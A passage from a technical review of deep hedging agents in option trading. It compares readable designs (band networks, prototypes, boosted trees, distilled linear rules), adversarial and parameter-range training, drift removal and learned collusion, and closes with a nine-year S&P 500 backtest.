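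A readable output doesn't guarantee good training either. Imaki and colleagues also hedged a lookback option, which pays according to the highest price the share reaches. At the highest trading cost, the band network's extra charge averaged 0.11 across five training runs but varied by about 0.14 either way.

Arzel and Lehdili (2026), in *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging*, build more theory into the band. Their network starts from the formula's half-width and learns only a correction, so a person can see how far it departs from a known rule. At all five cost levels they tried, it trained faster and reached lower risk than an ordinary network. It also traded less often.

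Arzel and Lehdili checked the network's bands against a numerical solution of the hedging problem, and the two agreed closely at trading costs of 0.1% and 1%. The agreement at 1% is weak evidence, because the numerical solution is doubtful at high costs. For a one-year call on a share priced at 1, the numerical solution gives a price of 0.0893 at a cost of 1% and 0.1175 at 5%. A dealer who never hedged would need only about 0.089 by the same risk measure, so the solution cannot be optimal. Arzel and Lehdili suggest several causes for the gap between this solution and their networks, including its restriction to trades of one fixed size, but leave the question open.

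Building theory into the agent also limits what it can learn. Arzel and Lehdili acknowledge that their design assumes the price behaviour behind Black-Scholes. In both designs the two distances can hardly go below zero, so the band practically always contains the Black-Scholes delta. Suppose that trading is almost free and the Black-Scholes delta is 0.50, but 0.45 is a better hedge every day because implied volatility falls when the index rises. Neither network could learn to stay at 0.45, because an agent that holds more than 0.50 would stop selling when it reached 0.50.

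### Comparing today with stored market states

In *ProtoHedge*, Faloughi, Guo and Luk (2025) design an agent that bases each trade on stored market states, called prototypes. They divide simulated market states into clusters and keep one state from each, which gives 100 prototypes in a Black-Scholes market and 500 in a market with changing volatility. Training then finds a trade for each prototype. On a given day, the agent measures the distance from the current state to every prototype, turns the distances into weights that add up to 1, and makes the weighted average of the prototypes' trades.

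For example, suppose three prototypes have squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 2. Each prototype's weight is proportional to e raised to minus its squared distance, so the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. If the prototypes' trades are to buy 0.10 of a share, do nothing and sell 0.20, the agent buys about 0.045 of a share, and a trader can check every step of the calculation.

The trader still can't tell why training gave the third prototype a sale of 0.20. The distances are also less intuitive than they appear. The agent first passes each state through a layer that rescales and mixes the inputs, so two states that seem alike to a trader may end up far apart. Faloughi and colleagues plot the five nearest prototypes as the explanation, but with 500 prototypes, those five may not account for most of the trade.

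A more serious problem arises in a crisis. If the market moves so far from every prototype that all three squared distances grow by 100, the weights stay the same. The explanation would look the same as before, although the current state resembles none of the prototypes. A bank could fix this by displaying the raw distances and setting an alarm on them.

Faloughi and colleagues suggest that such an agent could justify a large defensive trade by citing a similarity to a "2008-style financial crisis". Their prototypes come from simulations without price jumps, so none represents such a crisis. They leave historical data and trials with professional traders to future work.

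ProtoHedge's reported hedging performance was 0.40% worse than deep hedging's in the Black-Scholes market and 0.33% worse in the other, measured by the average over the worst half of outcomes. In the Black-Scholes market, however, ProtoHedge did 13.1% worse than the Black-Scholes hedge, which is the known answer there, and deep hedging did nearly 13% worse. Matching deep hedging is therefore only modest evidence that readability doesn't reduce performance.

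### Training decision trees to hedge

X Hedging, by Aaslund and colleagues, keeps the structure of deep hedging but replaces each day's network with a set of decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the share price is above 1.02, to reach a leaf that contains a number. The agent's position each day is the sum of the numbers from that day's trees.

Deep hedging trains a network by slightly changing each weight. This doesn't work with trees, because moving a threshold from 1.02 to 1.0201 usually changes nothing. Aaslund and colleagues instead use boosting, which adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. They start with the last trading day and work back to the first, keeping the positions on all other days fixed. They then revisit the days in random order, fifteen times.

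The program corrects a position using the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to that position. Suppose the loss is the square of the final profit, one path ended with a profit of −0.05, and the share rose by 1.00 just after the decision. The first derivative is 2 × (−0.05) × 1.00 = −0.10 and the second is 2 × 1.00² = 2. Dividing the first by the second and reversing the sign gives +0.05, and holding 0.05 more of the share would have brought the final profit to zero. All paths in the same leaf receive the same correction, and the program applies only a tenth of it at a time.

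This method restricts the choice of risk measure. Expected shortfall, which Buehler and colleagues used, has a second derivative of zero almost everywhere, so the trees couldn't learn from it. Aaslund and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging the squares of the worst half of outcomes.

The main test uses thirty-day options on a share priced at 1, with trading costs of 0.1%. The benchmark is Leland's hedge, a Black-Scholes delta with the volatility raised slightly to allow for costs.

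| | Leland's hedge | Deep hedging | X Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, average result | −0.0022 | −0.0020 | −0.0022 |
| Call, standard deviation | 0.0056 | 0.0059 | 0.0058 |
| Put, average result | −0.0027 | −0.0038 | −0.0023 |
| Put, standard deviation | 0.0042 | 0.0061 | 0.0046 |

For the call, the two learned agents have almost the same distribution of profits. Aaslund and colleagues measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and get 0.00015. They report an even smaller value for the put, 0.00011, but this is hard to reconcile with the table, because two bell curves with the table's averages and standard deviations would have a divergence of about 0.03. If the table is right, X Hedging did clearly better than deep hedging on the put. X Hedging also took about 30% less computing time on average.

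Each day, the only input to both learned agents is the share price. Neither receives its current holding, so neither can follow a no-transaction band. The comparison between them is fair, but it doesn't show how X Hedging would perform against a deep hedging network that receives yesterday's position, or against the band network.

X Hedging's strongest result comes from a test with less training data. When Aaslund and colleagues cut the training paths for the put from 200,000 to 20,000, X Hedging's positions stayed close to Leland's hedge, while deep hedging's often strayed far from it, especially when the share price was far from the strike. The evidence is plots of positions on three of the thirty days, and the authors smoothed X Hedging's curves in them, although the agent trades in steps. Share prices far from the strike are also the rarest, so errors there add less to the average hedging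 error than the plots might suggest.

Needing less data is an advantage, since banks have little of it. But 20,000 paths of thirty trading days amount to almost 2,400 years of market history, so a bank would still have to train X Hedging on simulated prices.

### How explainable is X Hedging?

Aaslund and colleagues trace one decision through one tree to show how a person could read the agent. The share price is 1.03, with two of ten trading dates left. The tree's questions lead to a leaf with the value 0.06, which they present as the hedge. But if the option is their usual call with a strike of 1, its delta in that state is roughly 0.8, so 0.06 can only be this tree's contribution to the sum, not the agent's full position.

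By the last round of training, the program may fit up to 85 trees for each day, with up to 25 leaves each. Each step is easy to follow, but to explain the actual position for one day, a person would have to trace a path through every tree for that day and add up as many as 85 numbers, most of which are corrections to earlier trees and mean little alone. Lipton makes the same point about linear models with thousands of inputs.

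Because the agent has only one input, its policy for each day is a single curve that gives a position for every share price. Anyone can draw this curve by running the agent at a few hundred prices, which is much easier than reading the trees. This works equally well for a neural network. Aaslund and colleagues plot the deep hedging curves next to those of X Hedging, and a trader can learn as much from one as from the other. In these experiments, the policy is readable mainly because it has one input, and the trees add little. If the agent also received its current holding and the implied volatility, one curve per day would no longer be enough for either model.

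The trees offer some information about reliability. The leaves of the traced tree contain between 21 and 1,952 training paths, and Aaslund and colleagues advise hedgers to watch out for leaves with few paths. This is sensible, but a bank could do a similar check on a neural network by counting the training paths near today's share price.

Aaslund and colleagues claim that users understand sums of trees, citing *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!* (Herm, Heinrich and colleagues, 2022) as showing that people comprehend such models almost as well as single trees. That study asked 201 medical students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how good an explanation seemed to them, but didn't test their comprehension. The models diagnosed heart disease from patient records or brain tumours from scans, and about four in ten of the students had no experience with AI.

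Herm and colleagues also used a different kind of tree model, the random forest, in which each tree makes a complete prediction and the model combines them. One tree from a forest is a rough version of the whole model, but one boosted tree is not, as the 0.06 shows. In a second experiment, the students preferred having any type of added explanation for a neural network to having none. The study therefore supports post-hoc explanations of deep hedging about as much as it supports X Hedging.

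*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), which did test comprehension, found that people were more likely to understand a model accurately from a plot of its decisions than from its architecture, even though the architecture fully described the model. This result favours the curves over the trees.

### A readable agent in a market with jumps

Aaslund and colleagues also tested X Hedging in a market where the share price occasionally jumps. The jumps are usually downwards and occur once every two years on average, so only about 4% of thirty-day paths contain one. The test has no trading costs and does not include deep hedging. The benchmark delta is calculated from the jump model itself, so it relies on the true behaviour of prices.

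Both hedges suffered extreme losses. On a share priced at 1, the worst loss was 0.70 for the benchmark and 0.68 for X Hedging, more than fifteen times the price of the option. In the worst 0.5% of cases, the benchmark lost 0.208 on average and X Hedging 0.182. But X Hedging did worse in less extreme cases. In 2.5% of cases, the benchmark lost more than 0.021 and X Hedging more than 0.036.

Being able to read the rule didn't help because no position in the share alone can prevent losses from both a large sudden fall and a large sudden rise. For example, a dealer sells a call with a strike of 1 for about 0.034 and holds half a share. If the share suddenly falls from 1 to 0.70, the dealer loses 0.15 on the half share, keeps the 0.034 and ends up 0.116 down. If it rises to 1.30 instead, the dealer owes the customer 0.30, gains 0.15 on the half share, keeps the 0.034 and is again 0.116 down. A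 smaller holding would reduce the first loss but increase the second.

Aaslund and colleagues point out that a dealer needs other instruments, such as options, to hedge jumps. The fault is in the list of instruments the agent may trade, which a bank can check without reading any of the trees. These losses also occurred in the kind of market the agent had trained for, so more training on the same paths probably wouldn't remove them.

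### Reducing a trading agent to a linear rule

A bank that already has a complicated agent can try to distil it into a simpler one. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) does this for an agent that trades a financial instrument using data from the order book, the list of waiting buy and sell orders. At each step the agent can buy one unit, sell one unit short or do nothing. Its reward is the profit from the next price change, with no trading costs.

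Distilling an agent usually means training a simple model to copy its actions, with every mistake counting equally. Dispoto and colleagues also use the agent's estimates of how much better one action is than another. A linear rule can't copy the agent everywhere, so if buying is worth 0.01 more than selling at a quiet moment and 1.00 more just before a large price move, their method gives more weight to copying the agent in the second case. On a pole-balancing task, this produced higher and more consistent scores than plain copying.

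The trading agent reduced to a simple rule. It compares the number of units buyers want at the best buying price with the number sellers offer at the best selling price. It buys if buyers want 500 and sellers offer 300, and sells short if the numbers are reversed. Dispoto and colleagues report that this rule is profitable when trading is free and that the linear policy performs satisfactorily compared with the original agent.

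The linear rule relies mainly on two inputs, whereas most of the agent's inputs mattered according to its own importance scores. The inputs the rule leaves out may have added little to profits, or they may have mattered in ways a linear rule can't express. Similar profits don't show which is true, because two policies can earn similar amounts while trading differently.

A bank that traded with the linear rule itself could ignore that question, but the rule has a weakness. The numbers of waiting orders change constantly, so the rule would trade constantly, and the trading costs could easily exceed its profits. A trader could see this in seconds from the rule, but much less easily from the original agent. That agent consisted of boosted trees. X Hedging offers this kind of model as the readable alternative to a neural network, but Dispoto and colleagues treat the agent as too complex to read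 without distillation.

### The case for readable agents

These results give some support to Rudin's claim that readable models need not perform worse. The band network outperformed the ordinary network because its structure suits the problem. The support is limited because the deep hedging agents in the other two comparisons were weak benchmarks. One missed a known answer by nearly 13%, and the other wasn't given its own holding as an input.

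A better argument for readable agents is that some of them have a complete list of parts to check. If policy B were a sum of trees, a tester could print every volatility threshold in it and would find the one at 40%, above which the policy stops hedging. With ProtoHedge, the bank could read the list of prototypes and, if none were above 40%, would at least know that the agent has no example to go by there. The band network has no such list, so the tester would still have to plot the band's edges at high volatilities.

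None of these studies tested whether traders could find a fault, so it is unknown whether traders would use such lists well. Researchers could settle this fairly cheaply with an experiment. They would plant an error like policy B's in several agents, give some traders the trees or prototypes and others a neural network with plots and SHAP charts, and count how many in each group found the error.

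## Simulated tests under conditions the agent was not trained for

Traders can test an agent on simulated prices even if they can't interpret how it makes decisions. They can use new price paths from the simulator used to train it, paths from a different simulator, or paths found by a program that searches for ones where the agent does badly. An agent can do very well on the first kind of path and badly on the other two.

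### New paths from the same simulator

Tests on new paths are meant to detect memorisation. *Deep empirical risk minimization in finance* shows that over-training makes a network's decisions "anticipative", as if it knew how each training path would continue. For example, if only one training path reaches 101.37 on day 5 and the price then falls, the network can learn to sell at 101.37, a rule that works perfectly in training but is useless on new paths.

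He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, tested hedging agents in the Heston market used in the original deep hedging experiment. Their score is the amount a dealer would have to charge to make the remaining risk acceptable, so lower is better. Ordinary agents trained on 5,000 paths averaged 6.21 on a million new paths, and the worst scored 10.62. An agent trained on 100,000 paths scored 1.95, close to the 1.94 that an optimal hedger needed in the original experiment.

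A score of 1.95 rules out serious memorisation but is little evidence of how the agent performs in unusual conditions, because positions in rare states hardly affect an average. Suppose implied volatility exceeds 40% on one path in 10,000, and policy B, which holds no hedge above that level, loses an extra 5 on each such path. Its average result worsens by only 0.0005. Testing on more paths doesn't help, because the proportion of such paths stays the same.

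### Training over a range of parameters

Deep hedging depends heavily on the simulator's model of the share price. Hirano, Minami and Imajo (2023), in *Adversarial Deep Hedging*, call this model crucial and note that researchers often fall back on traditional ones. Lütkebohmert, Schmidt and Sester (2021), in *Robust deep hedging*, keep a traditional kind of model but train the agent on a range of parameters. In their model the share price X changes by

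dX = (b₀ + b₁X) dt + (a₀ + a₁X)^γ dW

where dW is a random shock, the two b parameters set the drift (the average direction of the price), and a₀, a₁ and γ set the size of the fluctuations. The agent chooses a starting amount of cash d and holdings h to minimise the average of

(d + Σ hₖ(Xₖ₊₁ − Xₖ) − payoff)²

There are no trading costs. An ordinary agent trains with each parameter fixed, for example γ = 1. For the robust agent, the simulator draws new parameter values every day from ranges such as 0.5 to 1.5 for γ. Training the robust agent takes about a quarter longer.

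Lütkebohmert and colleagues then tested both agents on 50,000 paths with changing parameters. For a thirty-day call, the ordinary agent's error averaged 2.03 times the option's price, compared with 0.19 times for the robust agent.

The wrong parameters alone probably don't explain such a large gap. Because the simulator redraws them daily, high and low values largely cancel out over a month. Volatility on the test paths averages roughly 70% a year, compared with 55% in the ordinary agent's training. A Black-Scholes hedger who assumed 55% should miss by less than half the option's price. The ordinary network must have had some other problem too, perhaps with the positions it took at prices it had rarely encountered. Daily redrawing also means that the robust agent never trains on a full month of turbulence, as it would face in a crisis.

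The robust agent nevertheless did well in a real crisis. For each of 20 large US companies, Lütkebohmert and colleagues set the parameter ranges from the lowest and highest estimates since 2008. They then hedged an option that pays out if a share's average price over thirty trading days is below its starting price. The table gives the average error as a multiple of the option's price.

| Test period | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
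|---|---|---|
| March–April 2020 | 5.89 | 0.90 |
| Three later, calmer periods | 0.44 | 0.56 |

In calm conditions, the robust agent did worse than the ordinary agent. Its average error was about a quarter larger, and its worst error was 2.92, against 0.96. The protection in the crisis came from varying the volatility parameters. Fixing a₁ alone raised the crisis error to 5.14, while fixing either drift parameter hardly changed it. The 20 shares fell together in March 2020, so their results are evidence from one crisis, not 20 independent tests.

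### Training against the worst prices within a distance

A parameter range protects only against the kinds of change that its designer included. He and colleagues instead limit how far the distribution of price paths may move, and train against the most harmful distribution within that limit. Their objective is

min over θ of [ max over η within distance δ of μ of E(loss of agent θ on paths from η) ]

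Here θ stands for the network's weights, μ for the distribution of the training paths and η for a distorted version of μ. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into the other. He and colleagues measure the movement of a path by the largest change made to its price on any day.

The limit applies to the average movement across paths, so the attacker can concentrate the distortion on a few of them. If there are four paths, the average uses squared movements and δ is 0.1, the attacker can move all four by 0.1, or move one by 0.2 and leave the rest alone.

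Training alternates between two stages:

1. With the network fixed, a program calculates how the loss would change if each day's price changed slightly. It moves the prices in the harmful direction, with larger movements for the paths where they do the most damage, and repeats this 20 times.
2. With the distorted paths fixed, the program adjusts the network to reduce its loss on them, and in some versions on the original paths too.

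This takes about ten times as much computing as ordinary training.

Small price distortions can do real harm because the agent trades often. If the agent's trades don't change, raising one day's price by 0.10 costs it 0.10 for every share it buys that day. The attacker can raise prices when the agent buys and lower them when it sells, which works like an extra trading cost. With a distortion of 0.10 each day, an agent that trades a tenth of a share on each of thirty days loses 0.30. It may also react to the distorted prices by taking worse positions.

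| Distance of the attack | Ordinary agent | Agent trained at distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 4.32 |

An attack at a distance of 0.1, only 0.1% of the share price of 100, raises the ordinary agent's loss by 27%. Adversarial training roughly halves the loss under the strongest attack but raises it by about 3% when there is no attack.

The distortions would be hard to spot because, at distances below 0.1, they changed the paths' covariances little and their autocorrelations (how closely each price follows earlier ones) by less than 0.005. A bank that checks its simulator by comparing such statistics with historical prices could therefore miss a difference that affects its agent. But the attack is harsher than a real market, because the program uses the network's weights and each path's later prices to change the early ones. So the 2.45 measures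 how sensitive the agent is and does not predict its losses.

When training data are scarce, adversarial training also helps in ordinary conditions. With 5,000 paths, it cut the average score on new, undistorted paths from 6.21 to 2.86, probably because distorted examples are harder to memorise. With 100,000 paths, agents trained with and without it scored almost the same. He and colleagues chose the training distance that gave the best score on undistorted paths, which was 0.5 with 5,000 paths and 0.005 with 100,000. A bank with plenty of simulated data that chose the distance this way would get an agent with almost no added protection.

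The results were similar when He and colleagues changed the Heston parameters by up to 10%. That is a mild test, since a 10% increase would raise a parameter of 0.20 only to 0.22.

He and colleagues also compared their method with training over parameter ranges, using share prices of five companies. In the thirty trading days from March 9, 2020, agents trained over ranges beat ordinary agents for all five companies. Over 300 overlapping windows that ran until September 2021, they did worse than ordinary agents for four of the five, while adversarial training on fixed parameters gave the best result for every company. The researchers suggest that agents trained over ranges did worse because the historical ranges were out of date. Most of the 300 windows also fall after the crash, when wide ranges are a disadvantage, so the results fit the pattern that Lütkebohmert and colleagues found.

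### A better score from speculation

An agent can also improve its score without hedging any better. Suppose a dealer has sold a call, trading is free, and the agent maximises mean-variance utility, which is the average profit minus λ/2 times its variance. Delta already offsets the option's risk. If the agent holds an extra amount x, as a fraction of the notional (the value of the shares under the option), its utility over a year changes by

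xμ − (λ/2)x²σ²

where μ is the share's drift and σ its volatility. This is largest when μ − λxσ² = 0, so the agent adds

x = μ / (λσ²)

With a drift of 0.05 and a volatility of 0.20, as in Fathi and Hientzsch's simulator, and λ = 5, the extra holding is 0.05 / (5 × 0.04) = 0.25, so a dealer who needs half a share as a hedge would hold three quarters. On new paths from the same simulator, the extra quarter share earns 0.0125 a year on average, and the agent's score rises by 0.00625 after the penalty for variance. If the true drift is −0.05, the extra quarter share loses 0.0125 a year on average, or 1.25 on a share priced at 100.

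Getting the sign of the drift wrong is quite possible, because an estimate from ten years of prices with 20% volatility has a standard error of 0.063, which is larger than the drift itself. The mistake would show up very slowly in live results, because the profit on the extra holding varies by about 0.05 from year to year. An average loss of 0.0125 a year would take 64 years to be two standard errors away from zero.

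A SHAP chart would not reveal it either, because the extra 0.25 is in both today's position and the average one, and cancels out. The speculating agent would have the same attribution for every input as an agent without the extra 0.25. The only clue would be the average position, and a trader would have to know what it should be to notice the difference.

The same formula can produce the 0.45 hedge from the running example. With λ = 25 the extra holding is 0.05, so a dealer who owns the call and should be short 0.50 of a share would be short only 0.45. To test whether drift is the reason, a bank could retrain the agent on paths without drift. If the hedge returned to 0.50, the 0.05 difference had been a bet on rising prices. If it stayed near 0.45, the link between prices and implied volatility would be the more likely reason.

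### Removing the drift

In a 2021 paper, Buehler and colleagues describe how to remove the drift from any simulator, even one that is itself a neural network. They were concerned about what they call statistical arbitrage, a trading strategy that starts with nothing and makes money on average. After ten years of rising share prices, they note, the data give a machine the impression that holding shares and selling puts is a winning strategy. Their method has three steps:

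1. They train a network to trade with no option to hedge, so that anything it earns comes from speculation.
2. They give each simulated path a new weight. With exponential utility, the weight is proportional to e raised to −λ times the network's profit on that path, so paths on which speculation paid off count for less.
3. They train the hedging agent on the weighted paths.

Suppose a share is equally likely to rise by 1.20 or fall by 1.00, an average gain of 0.10. Weighting the rise at 45.5% and the fall at 54.5% makes the average gain zero without changing the possible price moves. When there are trading costs, the weights need only make the average gain smaller than the cost of trading.

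For exponential utility without trading costs, Buehler and colleagues show that the two parts separate exactly:

learned hedge = clean hedge + statistical arbitrage strategy

The second part is the same whichever option the bank has sold, so it is not a hedge, although it can improve the agent's score.

To test the method, they built a simulator from Euro Stoxx 50 data and trained a second speculator on the weighted paths. Its profits clustered tightly around zero, so there was little speculation left to find. In another simulator, they hedged an option with a fixed payout and then shifted the probabilities of the paths. The ordinary agent did much worse after the shift, while the clean agent's results hardly changed. But they chose shifts that hurt an agent that relied on the drift, so the test confirms that the clean agent doesn't depend on the drift but doesn't show how it would cope with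 a jump in volatility or trading costs.

### Deep hedging as delta hedging plus speculation

In *ディープヘッジとデルタヘッジの関連性と統計的裁定戦略の活用*, slides for their paper on deep hedging and delta hedging, Horikawa and Nakagawa (2024) reach a similar result for complete markets, where trading can reproduce any payoff exactly. There, the delta hedge cancels the option completely, so any difference between the agent's holdings and delta is a separate trading strategy. The agent chooses the strategy that scores best under its risk measure. If some strategy scores better than doing nothing, the agent will add it to the hedge.

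Real markets are not complete. François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, tested the idea in a simulated market where volatility changes and the share alone can't reproduce the option. They trained agents to hedge a 63-day call on a share priced at 100 by minimising expected shortfall at levels from 1% to 95%. At the 95% level, this is the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes.

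| Level of expected shortfall | Average profit from the difference | Correlation of the agent's holdings with delta |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 50% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| 85% | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| 95% | −0.37 | 0.97 |

At 50% and below, the agent had largely stopped hedging. It still scored much better than delta hedging (−0.61 against 0.18 for the 50% measure, where lower is better), so a bank that compared only these scores would choose an agent that was speculating. At 85% and above, the agent followed delta closely and improved on it slightly.

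This matters for the studies that judged agents by the worst half of outcomes (the 50% level). Whether their agents speculated depends on the drift in their training paths. François and colleagues used a strong drift of 0.06% a day, or about 15% a year, so the level at which speculation stops could differ in other markets.

Horikawa and Nakagawa recommend expected shortfall as a way to avoid estimating the drift, but the results in the table support this only for strict levels. François and colleagues doubt that removing statistical arbitrage is always enough, because the difference at the 50% level looked speculative but did not meet their definition. Their definition requires the risk measure to rate a strategy as better than doing nothing. Buehler and colleagues require only a positive average profit, so their weights would remove this strategy's gain as well. Even without drift, however,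 a very lenient measure gives the agent little reason to hedge, because it hardly penalises risk. A bank therefore has to check both the drift in the simulator and the strictness of the risk measure.

### Several learning traders in one market

So far, each simulated market has contained a single agent whose trades do not affect anyone else. In Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, several traders learn in the same market. In slides discussing the paper, Yang (2025) describes the setting as a repeated version of Kyle's 1985 trading model, in which some traders have private information about an asset's value. These traders learn by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action.

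Informed traders have a reason to trade less, because heavy trading moves the price and reveals their information. Suppose two traders each earn 12 cents a share, minus 1 cent for every thousand shares they trade in total. If each trades 3,000 shares, each earns $180. If one trades 4,000 and the other 3,000, the first earns $200 and the second $150. If both trade 4,000, each earns $160. Competition leads both to trade 4,000, although each would earn more if both traded 3,000.

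The simulated learning traders kept their profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent. Dou and colleagues identify two mechanisms. One is a price-trigger strategy, in which traders hold back until a price move suggests someone has traded aggressively, and then all trade aggressively as punishment. It arises when many investors don't respond to information and there is little random trading to obscure the price signal.

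The other mechanism, over-pruning, arises under different conditions and requires no threat. A trader tries 4,000 shares on a day when random orders cause a loss, rates that choice as bad and stops trying it. If both traders do this, they settle on 3,000.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so the word can't apply without agreement or intent. This is a reasonable point about the word, especially for over-pruning, where two programs simply make the same mistake. But Dou and colleagues report weaker competition and less efficient prices, and those effects are the same whatever the behaviour is called.

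A test of one agent could easily miss the excess profit, which appears only when someone compares the whole group with a competitive market. A trader who sees one program trade 3,000 shares would think it cautious, and an accurate explanation might attribute the decision to its private information and recent prices. Testers could also replace one program with an aggressive trader and see how the others respond. This would expose a price-trigger strategy, because the others would retaliate, but not over-pruning, because they would carry on as before.

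These are simple programs that speculate on private information, so the results do not show that hedging agents would collude. Hedging agents can affect each other more directly, though. If ten banks have sold similar options and use similar agents, all ten will sell shares when the price falls, which may push the price down further. A simulator in which trades do not move prices cannot reproduce this effect.

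### What a simulated result can establish

There is only one historical path of prices, as Cohen and colleagues point out, and nobody can rerun it with a different drift or higher trading costs. In a simulator, testers can create as many crises as they want. They can also change one condition and keep the rest the same, which makes a simulator the best place to find out why an agent behaves as it does.

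A failure in a simulator is informative even if the simulator is unrealistic. If policy B holds no hedge at a volatility of 60%, it will do the same in a real market that gives it the same inputs. But the simulator can't show how often such inputs will occur or how much the policy will lose when they do. For example, X Hedging's losses in the jump test depended on the size and frequency of the simulated jumps.

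A pass is weaker evidence, because it covers only the conditions in the test. Even an adversarial search can miss a large fault. An attack that moves prices by a tenth of one percent would not raise volatility from 20% to 40%, so it would not reach the level at which policy B stops hedging. Allowing larger movements might not help either. The attack program follows small changes in the loss, and these would not lead it towards the fault, because policy B behaves normally until volatility reaches 40%.

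Choosing the distance also takes judgement. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to it and that the best value may differ between models. A distance of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a probability, so a bank can't use it to work out how often an agent that passes the test will fail. To estimate that, the bank needs evidence about how real prices behave, especially how often they break the patterns the agent trained on.

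## Tests on market data: a hedge that was understood and still failed

Backtests, which run an agent through past prices as if it were trading at the time, provide some of that evidence. Zernikov backtested agents on S&P 500 options, then worked out what they had learned, rewrote the agents as short formulas and traced the causes of their two bad years. What the agents had learned made economic sense, but it still failed when the market stopped behaving as it had in the training data.

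### A separate agent for each year

Zernikov's agent owns one call and shorts a varying amount of the index to hedge it. Each episode follows one option for 21 trading days, and the agent resets the hedge daily. Its four inputs are the index's forward price relative to the strike, the time left, the current holding and the implied volatility. It isn't given delta, so it must have learned any resemblance to the Black-Scholes hedge from prices. The benchmark is a Black-Scholes hedge recalculated every day from that day's implied volatility. Zernikov set trading costs to zero to separate the choice of hedge from the effort to save on trades.

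The study uses a walk-forward test. For the 2022 test, Zernikov trained an agent on data up to 2020, used 2021 to choose between versions of it, and ran the chosen version on 2022. For 2023, every period moved forward by a year. The nine tests cover 2015 to 2023, and each uses an agent that a bank could have had at the start of that year. If the data had been split at random, the agent would have trained on the weeks just before and after those in its test.

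The agents are TD3 agents, and their daily reward is

reward = 10 × (0.03 + X − |X|)

where X is the day's hedging error on an index scaled to about 100. If X is a gain, X and |X| cancel and the reward is 0.3, however large the gain. If X is a loss, the reward is 0.3 minus 20 times the loss, so a loss of 0.05 scores −0.7 and a loss of 0.10 scores −1.7.

By this measure, the 0.50 and 0.45 hedges in the running example perform equally well if the two days are equally common, because each hedge loses 0.10 in total. The smaller hedge does better if implied volatility usually moves in the opposite direction to the index.

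### What the agents learned

In every test year, the agents hedged less than Black-Scholes on average. The gap ranged from 0.009 in 2017 to 0.052 in 2020. It was widest when implied volatility was high and when the index was below the strike. For calls far in the money, the agents sometimes hedged more than Black-Scholes.

Finance researchers already knew a reason to hedge less. Hull and White (2017), in *Optimal delta hedging for options*, derived a hedge from the expected change in volatility when the price moves. In Zernikov's notation, the hedge that minimises the variance of the daily error is approximately

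hedge = delta + vega × Cov(dσ, dS) / Var(dS)

Vega is the change in the option's price per unit change in implied volatility. The fraction is how far implied volatility typically moves when the index moves by 1. For the thirty-day call from the first section, delta is 0.51 and vega is about 0.114 per percentage point of volatility. Suppose implied volatility typically falls by half a percentage point when the index rises by 1. The call then gains 0.057 less than delta predicts, so the best hedge is about 0.45.

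But a smaller hedge can also be a bet on rising prices. Both portfolios hold the same call and neither pays trading costs, so the daily difference between their results equals the gap between their hedges times the index's move. The agents' average profit was higher than that of Black-Scholes in all nine years except 2022, when the index fell.

Zernikov favours the volatility explanation, and the pattern of losses supports it. Of the money Black-Scholes lost on losing days, 42% was lost on days when the index and the call rose but implied volatility fell, which is when a smaller hedge helps. The agents' largest share of losses, 41%, came on days when all three fell. But both explanations can be true. Zernikov did not retrain the agents on data with the upward trend removed, which would have shown how much each contributed.

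### Nine years of results

The table compares the agents with Black-Scholes. Downside variance measures the spread of bad results at the end of the 21 days, while ordinary variance also counts unusually good ones. An asterisk marks a difference that is significant at the 5% level.

| Test year | Average hedge | Reward per episode | Downside variance | Ordinary variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.036 | +1.9* | −55%* | −16% |
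| 2016 | −0.035 | +1.3* | −35%* | −3% |
| 2017 | −0.009 | +0.4* | −15%* | +21% |
| 2018 | −0.026 | +0.5 | −37% | +1% |
| 2019 | −0.027 | +1.2* | −43%* | −17% |
| 2020 | −0.052 | −0.5 | −49%* | −1% |
| 2021 | −0.033 | +1.7* | −36%* | +15% |
| 2022 | −0.045 | −1.9* | −6% | −11% |
| 2023 | −0.019 | +0.1 | −15%* | +69%* |

Downside variance was significantly lower in seven years, and reward was significantly better in five. So many differences are unlikely to be due to chance, and Zernikov got similar results in two more training runs from other random starting points. The loss of reward in 2022 and the higher ordinary variance in 2023 appeared in all three runs.

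The agents gave less protection against extreme losses. Their average over the worst 5% of results was significantly better than that of Black-Scholes only in 2021.

### 2022: falling prices without rising volatility

The S&P 500 fell by 19.9% in 2022. The index and the call both lost value on 54.7% of the hedging days, the largest share in any of the nine years. On those days, the Black-Scholes hedge recovered about 1.01 times the call's average loss, while the agent's hedge recovered only 0.92 times that loss. On average, the agent lost 0.045 on each of those days and Black-Scholes gained 0.005.

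In most years, rising implied volatility would have offset part of the call's loss when the index fell. In 2022, a fall in the index by itself lowered the call's value by an average of 0.520, and the change in implied volatility added back only 0.014. The agent was therefore correcting for an effect that had almost disappeared. Per episode, it earned 5.47 units less reward than Black-Scholes on days when the index and the call both fell, and only 3.56 units more on all other days.

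Market observers noticed the same change. *The VIX Index and Muted Volatility in 2022* (Phillips, 2022) reported that the VIX, an index of the implied volatility of S&P 500 options, rose by 53% in the first half of 2022, compared with an average of 88% in earlier six-month periods when share prices fell by 20% to 25%. There were 53 earlier periods, but they overlap, so they represent only a few bear markets. But Bloomberg's *Wall Street Searching for Clues Behind the VIX’s Very Weird Year* (2022) also reported that the VIX and the share index had moved in the same direction 26% of the time, the most since 2006. Strategists explained that investors had expected higher interest rates and had already sold shares, so they had less need to buy options as protection.

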